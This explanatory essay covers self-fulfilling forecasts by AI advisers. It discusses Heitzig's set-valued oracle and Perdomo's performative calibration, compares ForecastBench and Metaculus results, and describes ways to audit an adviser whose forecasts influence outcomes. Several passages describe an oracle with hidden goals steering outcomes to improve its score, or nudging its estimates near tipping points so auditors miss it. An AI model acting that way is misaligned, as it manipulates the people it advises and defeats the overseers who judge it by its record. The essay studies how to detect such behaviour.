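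That is a fragile reason to rescue a bank. If the regulator acted only on forecasts above 50%, the forecast with the smallest error would still be 50%, but the regulator would not rescue the bank. When two forecasts have nearly equal errors but very different consequences, the software should use the harm criterion to choose between them, as it does when several forecasts would come true.

### Answering with a set

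Heitzig objects to letting the oracle choose among the forecasts, because a capable system could learn to pick the ones that lead to outcomes it prefers. He proposes that the oracle instead report a set of probabilities, using a rule that the designers fix beforehand. The report would still influence people, but the oracle would no longer choose which forecast to give.

In the worked example, a startup founder asks an oracle how likely the startup is to succeed. Announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that figure correct. If the oracle says nothing, the chance is 40%. Announcing a range of probabilities also affects the outcome. The founder reacts to the middle of the range but finds a wide range unsettling, which pulls the chance of success back towards 40%.

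Checking that a set contains the chance of success once people have heard the set is too weak a test. A set containing only 10% and a set containing only 90% both pass, so someone would still have to choose between them. The full range from 0% to 100% always passes but is useless.

Heitzig therefore requires strong self-consistency. Someone who hears a set may take all of it seriously, narrow it down to some of its members, or ignore it. A set is strongly self-consistent if it contains the results of all these readings and nothing else. In symbols,

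C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C},

where C is the set, C′ is any part of it, including the empty part, and f(C′) is the chance of success if people act on that part.

A set containing only 10% now fails, because people who ignored it would have a 40% chance of success, and 40% isn't in the set. The full range also fails, because it includes 100% and no reading of it makes success certain.

### Building the smallest set

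Many sets may pass this stricter test, but one of them is always contained in all the others, and the oracle reports that one. This smallest set exists by the Knaster-Tarski theorem, because enlarging a set can only add readings, and so can only add results.

To find it for the startup, the oracle starts with no answer at all. That gives a 40% chance of success, so 40% must be in the set. If people heard 40%, the chance would fall to 31%, so 31% goes in as well. People could now act on 31% alone, which would give 23%, or on both figures together, which would give 27%. The set has grown to 40%, 31%, 27% and 23%. Four figures allow 16 readings, and the process continues until no reading produces anything new. (In some cases the oracle must also add values that the results approach but never quite reach.)

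On a fine grid of probabilities, Heitzig finds that the smallest set contains every probability from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. It leaves out the more hopeful forecasts of 80% and 90% because the process started at 40%, below the tipping point at 80%, and drifted down to 10%.

A second version of the rule starts with a set containing 40% and all three self-consistent forecasts. For the startup, it gives the whole interval from 10% to 90%. Heitzig leaves open which version is better.

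The method doesn't require a continuous response, so it also gives an answer for the troubled bank. Suppose the regulator doesn't act without a forecast, and reacts to any set by either arranging a rescue or not. The smallest set is then 20% and 80%. This set is correct, but the conditional forecasts are more useful because they also show which figure goes with a rescue.

### When the answer is an interval

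An answer made up of an interval and scattered points is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers allowing only intervals. If the response meets three conditions, the interval runs from the baseline (the chance of the event with no forecast) to the self-consistent forecast that repeated correction would reach from there. The response must have no jumps, a higher single forecast must never lower the chance of the event, and a range must never produce a chance outside those that the individual forecasts in it would produce.

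The startup example violates the third condition at high probabilities. Announcing 95% alone gives a 93.3% chance of success and announcing 100% gives 95%, but announcing the range from 95% to 100% gives only 92.7%, because the range unsettles the founder. The formula still gives the right interval here, 10% to 40%, because announcing any range within that interval gives a chance of success that is also within it.

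In the bank run example, suppose depositors' reactions to ranges meet the third condition. The oracle would report 10% to 30% if the baseline were 30%, and 70% to 90% if it were 70%. Using the self-consistent forecast nearest to the baseline can go wrong. For example, a baseline of 55% is closer to 90% than to 10%, but repeated correction from 55% leads down to 10%.

### How useful a set would be

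The width of the answer is the most obvious drawback. An investor who hears that a startup's chance of success is between 10% and 90% learns very little. The narrower answer, 10% to 40%, is more informative, but it doesn't show that a confident forecast could have made success 90% likely.

The designers' choice of rule also affects the outcome. These are the results for the startup under Heitzig's assumptions about how people react:

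| What the oracle reports | Resulting chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% |
| The interval from 10% to 40% | 22% |
| The interval from 10% to 90% | 41% |

Reporting the narrower interval cuts the startup's chance of success from 40% to 22%. Whoever picked the rule, rather than the oracle, made that choice, perhaps without realising it. Fixing a rule beforehand therefore protects against an oracle with goals of its own, but the answer still isn't neutral for the founder. Designers who care about the result would need to compare the rules by their consequences, which brings them close to the open criteria of Scientist AI.

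The method also depends heavily on the oracle's own estimates of how people would react. The oracle needs an estimate for every reading of every set it considers, but people react only to the answer it publishes. Heitzig lists this as an open problem. The lender had the same difficulty, because its records could not show how applicants would have done with a different forecast.

Near a tipping point, a small error in the oracle's estimate can greatly change its forecast. If the oracle estimates the baseline chance of a bank run at 59%, it reports 10% to 59%. If it estimates 61%, it reports 61% to 90%. An oracle with a hidden goal could no longer choose the answer directly, but it could get the same effect by shifting its estimate by two points. Auditors would have trouble detecting this, since an honest oracle could make an error of that size.

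Finally, rewarding an oracle for reporting the right set is hard. One startup's success or failure can't show whether "10% to 40%" was a good answer, and a rule that rewarded the oracle whenever the observed success rate fell inside its range would encourage very wide ranges. Heitzig avoids this by scoring single probabilities instead of the set. A model predicts one probability for each answer that the oracle might give, and a proper scoring rule compares the prediction for the published answer with what happened. A separate search then uses the predictions to construct the set. Training must not reward the model for the search's result, or the incentive to steer would return.

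Sets could also be useful for safety checks. If the estimated chance of harm is a range, software can act on the highest value in the range. Heitzig suggests that a guardrail could then publish, abstain or refer the decision to someone else, whereas a single estimate would normally lead to a yes or a no.

### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

A forecaster can achieve calibration without anyone deciding which outcome is best. Perdomo's result on randomised forecasts covers even the troubled bank. Perdomo also proves that a forecaster with many similar cases can find such forecasts efficiently without knowing the response function.

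One suitable method handles cases one at a time. Before each forecast, the forecaster reviews its past errors, giving more weight to cases that resemble the new one and to forecasts close to the one it is considering. It raises the candidate forecast if events happened more often than forecast and lowers it if they happened less often, searching for the value at which the weighted errors cancel out. After enough cases, the forecaster has a long list of the rules it used, and it picks one at random for each new case.

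The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, about as fast as in ordinary forecasting. But by Perdomo's formula, a forecaster needs about 177,000 cases to be 95% sure of passing 100 chosen tests of calibration with an error below five percentage points. This is a worst-case figure, and real forecasters may need far fewer cases, though a newspaper forecasting bank runs would still have trouble finding enough banks.

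Calibration can't choose between the three bank-run forecasts, because all of them are calibrated. Perdomo also shows that calibration can lead to a very uninformative forecast. In the example, the chance of an event is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower if the forecast is above 50%. No forecast is exactly right, but a forecaster who could accept an error of one point could choose any number.

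A forecaster that insists on calibration ends up alternating at random between 50% and a number just above it. When it forecasts less than 50%, the event happens slightly more often than forecast, so it moves up. When it forecasts more than 50%, the event happens slightly less often than forecast, so it moves down. The forecasts match the results on average, but the event becomes as unpredictable as a coin toss. The average Brier score is about 0.25, and the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. Announcing either 0% or 100% would have given a score of 0.01.

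Perdomo concludes that in such settings a good forecaster should also shape the outcome. That makes sense for a school that forecasts which pupils will drop out, because nearly everyone wants fewer dropouts. But the Brier score doesn't show which outcome is better. Forecasts of 0% and 100% would each come true here, so they score equally well, even if the event is a bank run. Perdomo notes that developers could use a score that rewards the outcome itself, but they would first have to decide which outcome they want.

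## Judging an influential adviser by its accuracy record

Few people who consult an AI adviser can inspect how its developers trained it or how it chooses between forecasts, but they can usually see its past forecasts and what happened after each one. This record is some of the best evidence of how well the adviser understands the world, provided its forecasts don't influence the outcomes. When they do, the record can make a harmful adviser look excellent or a useful one look incompetent.

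### The argument from accuracy to judgment

The modern case for judging experts by their accuracy comes largely from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts how Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock collected predictions that events would eventually confirm or refute, and found that the specialists had done barely better than chance. His resulting book, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), used forecasts to test judgment. He later identified a small group of people who were good at forecasting and called them superforecasters.

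Experts and language models can explain almost any opinion plausibly, so a persuasive explanation is weak evidence of understanding. A good forecasting record is much harder to fake, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made. If a forecaster consistently gives high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't, over hundreds of unrelated questions, the most likely reason is that it understands something about what causes them. A government choosing between two advisers would then have good reason to prefer the one with the better record.

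### How accurate AI forecasters are

ForecastBench is a continuing test that asks AI systems about events that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, runs it. A forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. In Harford's example, a forecaster scores 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to events that all happen and a 31.1% chance to events that all fail to happen. The index is therefore

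100 × (1 − √average Brier score).

These are the scores that Harford reported in October 2026, with the equivalent Brier scores:

| Forecaster | ForecastBench index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI system | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary person | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| General language model without special tuning | Just over 61 | About 0.15 |
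| Someone who always says 50% | 50 | 0.25 |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best system in July came from the company Cassi AI. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The system was one of the first AI systems to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms. Those questions often concern one-off events, where looking up past data helps less.

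The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so they and the current AI systems have answered different questions, and the institute has to adjust statistically for differences in difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems that keep improving with how people performed in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the institute itself accepts that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

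Contests in which people and machines answer the same questions avoid this problem and give a similar result. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a seasonal cup open to both. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places on 20 August 2026. An AI won the cup for the first time that September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

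Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935). Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Together, these results are strong evidence that the best AI systems now forecast ordinary public events about as well as the best people.

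### Why influence hardly matters in these tests

Harford's examples of test questions include whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia. Ukrainian politicians are very unlikely to choose an election date because of an AI system's entry in a forecasting contest. Such entries are also very unlikely to affect the answers to the ForecastBench questions that software generates from economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. Because the forecasts have practically no effect on the outcomes, honest reporting gives the best expected score, and a system can improve its average only by predicting better.

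Accuracy on such questions is good evidence of knowledge, but an adviser also needs to know what a decision would change. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI systems were still behind superforecasters on conditional questions in November 2026.

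Forecasting skill may not carry over between subjects either. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. A single miss like this could be bad luck, but Alexander describes it as part of a pattern of underestimating AI progress every year.

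### When the same system has readers

Suppose a finance ministry hires the system that won the contest. The system's knowledge hasn't changed, but people now act on its answers, so honest reporting may no longer give the best score. Its contest record can't show how it will respond to this change, just as training scores couldn't distinguish the three traffic models. The record does show that the system predicts events well, so it can probably also predict how its readers will react, which it would need to do to steer outcomes.

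Accurate forecasts of company earnings can become influential. *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) compared forecasts from the startup Samaya with Wall Street's estimates, and Samaya won 40 times out of 50. If the two were equally good and the 50 results were independent, Samaya would get 40 or more wins by luck less than once in 80,000 tries. But Wall Street's estimates serve as targets, and many chief executives' jobs depend on meeting them. If investors began to treat Samaya's figures as the targets, executives would have a reason to hit those instead, perhaps by delaying some spending until the next quarter. Samaya's accuracy would then improve even if its method stayed the same.

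Low prices make this kind of influence more likely. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question, whereas anyone can ask an AI forecaster immediately. A system that nobody consulted while it was building its record may soon have a very large audience.

### Three records

The charity adviser announces an 80% chance of success because that forecast gets the best expected Brier score, but 72.5% of the appeals succeed. A calibration check will show the gap of 7.5 percentage points, although it takes about 140 appeals for the gap to reach two standard errors. Someone who looks only at the Brier score will prefer this adviser to an honest one.

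Pooling different kinds of question can hide the gap. Suppose the adviser also forecasts traffic jams, where announcing a higher chance makes a jam less likely. The influence is as strong as before but in the opposite direction, and the self-consistent forecast is 86%. The adviser then gets its best score by announcing 80%, and jams occur 87.5% of the time. In a record with equal numbers of forecasts about appeals and jams, events rated at 80% happen exactly 80% of the time. The adviser looks perfectly calibrated, although it overstated the probability for every appeal and understated it for every jam.

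In the bank-run example, even a careful calibration check can't separate a forecast of 10% from one of 90%, because both are calibrated. Both also have an expected Brier score of 0.09, and their expected logarithmic scores are equal because a run with a 90% chance is as predictable as one with a 10% chance. A Brier score of 0.09 is 70 on the ForecastBench index, so an adviser that made runs likely by announcing 90% would, before any adjustment for difficulty, score slightly better than a typical superforecaster.

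Warnings produce the opposite mistake. Suppose an adviser correctly estimates that a disaster has an 80% chance of happening if nobody acts. It announces 80%, people take precautions, and the chance falls to 10%. Its average Brier score is

0.1 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.58.

Another adviser always says 50%. That forecast alarms nobody, so no one takes precautions, the chance of disaster stays at 80%, and the adviser scores 0.25. Over 100 such cases, about 80 disasters occur with this adviser and about 10 with the other, whose score is much worse.

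The first adviser couldn't have fixed its score by announcing 10%, the figure that turned out to be right. If people take precautions only when the forecast is at least 60%, announcing 10% leaves the danger at 80% and gives a score of 0.65. The best-scoring forecast in whole percentages is 59%, which gives 0.20 and is just too low to make anyone act. An organisation that kept the advisers with the best Brier scores would therefore favour those whose warnings were slightly too low to prompt precautions.

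An adviser that gives good warnings can also have exactly the same record as one that raises false alarms. The second adviser might announce 80% when the danger was 10% all along, and people might take precautions that do nothing. Disasters again follow 10% of its warnings, and it again scores 0.58. We can't tell from the forecasts and outcomes alone which of these advisers saved anyone.

### Accurate models that harm patients

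Hospitals face the same problem when they use predictions to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with advanced cancer. The hospital builds a model to predict who will survive six months, and continues to treat only those with good prospects. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

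Some invented figures show why the hospital might not notice. Suppose that half the patients have fast-growing tumours and that radiotherapy makes no difference to the rest:

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumours | 70% (treated) | 70% (treated) |
| Survival with fast-growing tumours | 50% (treated) | 30% (untreated) |
| Survival overall | 60% | 50% |
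| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Average Brier score | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Discrimination is a model's ability to tell patients who will survive from those who won't. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting a tie as half. In the example, AUC rises because the model has widened the difference between the two tumour groups. The Brier score stays the same because, for patients with fast-growing tumours, the larger error exactly offsets the lower uncertainty. If the hospital then retrains the model on the new results, the model will predict 30% for these patients and the Brier score will improve to 0.21.

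A calibration check before retraining would show that something had changed, because the model predicted 50% survival for a group in which only 30% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old records can stay calibrated after the hospital starts using it only if it has no effect on outcomes. Either it changes nobody's treatment, or it changes treatment only for patients to whom the treatment makes no difference. So a hospital shouldn't be reassured when a model meant to improve treatment stays perfectly calibrated.

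A helpful model can appear to be failing. Suppose half the patients have a 30% risk of a heart attack and half have a 10% risk, and nobody receives a preventive drug. A hospital then starts giving the drug to everyone the model rates as high-risk, which cuts their risk to 12%. The share of patients who have heart attacks falls from 20% to 11%, but the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw the model.

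van Amsterdam and colleagues list the combinations in which a change in AUC indicates harm or benefit. In their simple setting, the evaluator needs to know whether the hospital previously treated everyone or nobody, and whether the model predicts a good outcome or a bad one. Their simulations, which used ordinary treatment effects, included harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. This work establishes that accurate models can harm patients without any drop in discrimination, but it includes no records from real hospitals, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The proofs about discrimination also assume that the model distinguishes only two kinds of patient.

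### Errors that strengthen trust

A forecast can build a good record even if it contains no information. In *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens imagine a police department whose crime-prediction software develops a bug that makes its predictions random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots. Another rotates the officers at the hotspots each day to share the difficult work, but keeps their number the same. A third sends officers away from the hotspots to reduce their stress.

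Suppose every area has a 30% chance of recording a lot of crime with ordinary patrols and a 60% chance with extra ones, whether or not the software predicts a hotspot there. A captain who sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots finds that these areas record a lot of crime twice as often as others do, and concludes that the software works. A captain who rotates the extra officers among all areas sees no difference, and one who sends them only to other areas sees less recorded crime in the hotspots. Those two have a reason to investigate, but the first captain, who used the predictions in the normal way, doesn't discover the fault.

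That captain will probably rely on the software even more next month. King and Mertens call this a credibility feedback loop, because each self-fulfilled prediction increases trust in the next one. If the data scientists also retrain the software on the new crime figures, the random errors will affect its future predictions too.

This can happen even when people are careful. King and Mertens describe doctors who use a neurological test to predict that a patient in a coma will have a poor outcome. The doctors withdraw life support for the patient's sake, and the patient dies. They know that their decision led to the death. But if they always withdraw life support after a poor test result, they will never see a patient recover after one, however often the test is wrong. They can easily mistake this lack of contrary evidence for a good record.

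King and Mertens recommend comparing such cases with a control group in which nobody uses the prediction, but they accept that people often need to act before anyone can run a controlled study. Without one, an evaluator can still learn a good deal from an influential adviser's record by checking it in several ways.

### Sort the questions by influence

The evaluator should first group past questions by who read the forecasts and what those readers could have done, then score each group separately. Suppose an adviser answers 900 contest questions with an average Brier score of 0.10 and 100 questions for a finance ministry with an average of 0.20. The overall average of 0.11 is almost useless for judging its work for the ministry. The contest score measures what the adviser knows, but the ministry score needs closer study whether it is bad or suspiciously good, because the ministry may have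 changed the outcomes by acting on the forecasts.

Questions whose outcomes the adviser's forecasts influence may simply be harder to predict. The evaluator can check this by asking another capable forecaster the same questions and keeping its answers private. For the charity appeals, a private forecast of 70% would score better than the published 80%. But for the banks, a private forecaster who knew that the adviser had announced 90% would also say 90%, and the two would tie.

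Questions that are already settled can quickly provide a record free of influence, because no forecast can change the past. But Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that tests using such questions often give away the answers. Suppose that in 2025 an evaluator asks a model to forecast, as if it were 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the evaluator already knows the answer, it must be no. Paleka and colleagues found such giveaways in at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another. Live questions take longer, but they give a more trustworthy record if nobody acts on the forecasts.

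An evaluator can also sort forecasts into the wrong group by overlooking some of their readers or by ignoring that an adviser's influence can grow while its record accumulates. Forecasts from two years ago may belong in the group with no influence even if today's forecasts on the same subject don't.

### Compare published forecasts with withheld ones

If the adviser's clients can withhold some forecasts at random, the evaluator can measure the effect of publishing, and the withheld forecasts provide an accuracy record that the adviser couldn't have improved by steering outcomes. Detecting a small effect takes hundreds of cases, but the bank-run example would need far fewer. If 30% of banks have runs when nobody hears a forecast and 90% do when the adviser announces a 90% chance of a run, about a dozen banks in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference, provided that a run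 at one bank doesn't cause runs at others.

The adviser must know which situation to forecast. On the road where a broadcast puts drivers off, the right forecast is 61.5% if the station will broadcast it and 80% if it won't. An evaluator who scored the 61.5% forecast on evenings without a broadcast would wrongly mark it down. The fairest method is to ask for both figures every time and score the one that applies. As with the counterfactual oracle, the adviser shouldn't be able to tell in advance which one will be scored.

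This comparison measures influence but doesn't show why the adviser chose its forecast. An adviser that announces 10% for the banks and reduces the share with runs from 30% to 10% influences depositors, just as one that announces 90% does. The comparison can also miss influence that the adviser shares with other forecasters. Paleka and colleagues warn that AI forecasters may copy prediction market prices. If the adviser's forecast and the market price are both 90%, withholding the forecast will change little, because depositors can still see the price.

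### Check whether outcomes are becoming easier to predict

An adviser that steers for a better Brier score tends to make events more certain. To look for this, the evaluator can divide the score for each group of similar questions into error and uncertainty, and see which part has changed. Suppose a charity adviser used to announce 70%, and 70% of appeals succeeded. Now its influence has a strength of 0.5, it announces 100%, and 85% of appeals succeed:

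| | Error | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Now | 0.0225 | 0.1275 | 0.150 |

The forecasts have become less accurate, and the score improved only because the appeals became easier to predict. Always announcing the average success rate would have tied with the adviser earlier and would beat it now, so comparing the adviser with this simple rule quickly reveals the problem.

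Outcomes may become more predictable for reasons other than steering, and the change may be welcome. The results of a charity's appeals could become more predictable because the economy is calmer, or an adviser might help a school identify struggling pupils so early that almost none drop out. The evaluator should therefore compare the trend with similar charities or schools that don't use the adviser. This check can also miss an adviser with some other goal, since the outcomes it steers towards might be no easier to predict.

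Another warning sign is that many forecasts become extreme together. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can improve its chance of winning a contest by betting everything on one scenario. Suppose one election will settle 100 questions and each of two parties has a 50% chance of winning. A forecaster that answers 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25. One that answers as though a particular party is certain to win gets either 0, which is perfect, or 1. Its average score of 0.5 is worse than 0.25, but it has a 50% chance of a perfect record. If voters or donors follow its forecasts, it may also make its chosen scenario more likely. The evaluator should count such a record as evidence about one election, not as 100 separate successes.

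### Score warnings against the case where nobody acts

An adviser that issues warnings should give conditional forecasts, so that the evaluator can score the forecast that matches what people did. In the disaster example, the adviser would forecast an 80% chance of disaster without precautions and 10% with them. When people took precautions, its average Brier score would be 0.09, instead of the 0.58 it would get for forecasting 80%.

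The adviser's estimate of the risk if no one acts still needs testing, because people acted on it. Suppose that after 100 warnings, 20 places took no precautions because a relief fund happened to run out of money. If disasters struck 16 of them, the warnings were about right, but if disasters struck only two, the adviser was probably raising false alarms. Twenty cases are enough to distinguish a true risk of 80% from one of 10%, since the standard error is at most about nine percentage points.

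The reliability of this test depends on why people didn't act. If some towns ignored the warnings because their engineers had good reasons to think the towns were safe, few of those towns will suffer disasters, and the adviser will look more alarmist than it is. If everyone acts, as they should when the danger is grave, there are no cases to score, and an adviser can keep claiming credit for preventing disasters that were never likely.

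Simulations can partly fill that gap. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to test forecasts about cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with a real country. They could test an adviser's influence the same way, by giving the players different forecasts from the same starting point. An adviser that does badly in the game probably shouldn't be trusted with harder questions, but doing well is weaker evidence, because the real world is much harder to forecast.

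### Judge the decisions by their results

None of these checks measures whether the adviser's clients are better off. To measure that, someone has to decide which results matter, such as the number of bank runs or of patients alive after six months, and count them separately from the accuracy scores. Without this count, there is no basis for preferring the adviser that announced 10% for the banks to the one that announced 90%.

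van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test for a medical model. Researchers choose at random which doctors can see its predictions, then compare the results of all the patients in each group. In the radiotherapy example, detecting the fall in survival from 60% to 50% would take nearly 400 patients in each group, and more if patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results. Comparing patients before and after the hospital introduced the model would be easier but less reliable, because other treatments may have changed at the same time.

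A finance ministry has only one economy, so it can't run such a trial on its largest decisions. But before officials see the forecast, it can ask them to write down what they would do. The evaluator can then focus on the decisions that the forecast changed and ask independent experts whether those changes were sensible given what the officials knew. This gives much weaker evidence than a trial, and it misses any effect the forecast has on depositors or investors who read it themselves.

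Even good results need careful reading, because an average can improve while one group of patients does worse. Harford adds a harm that may take years to appear. Forecasting is valuable partly because it makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together, and officials who simply read the adviser's number lose that practice. They may be less able to notice when the adviser is wrong.
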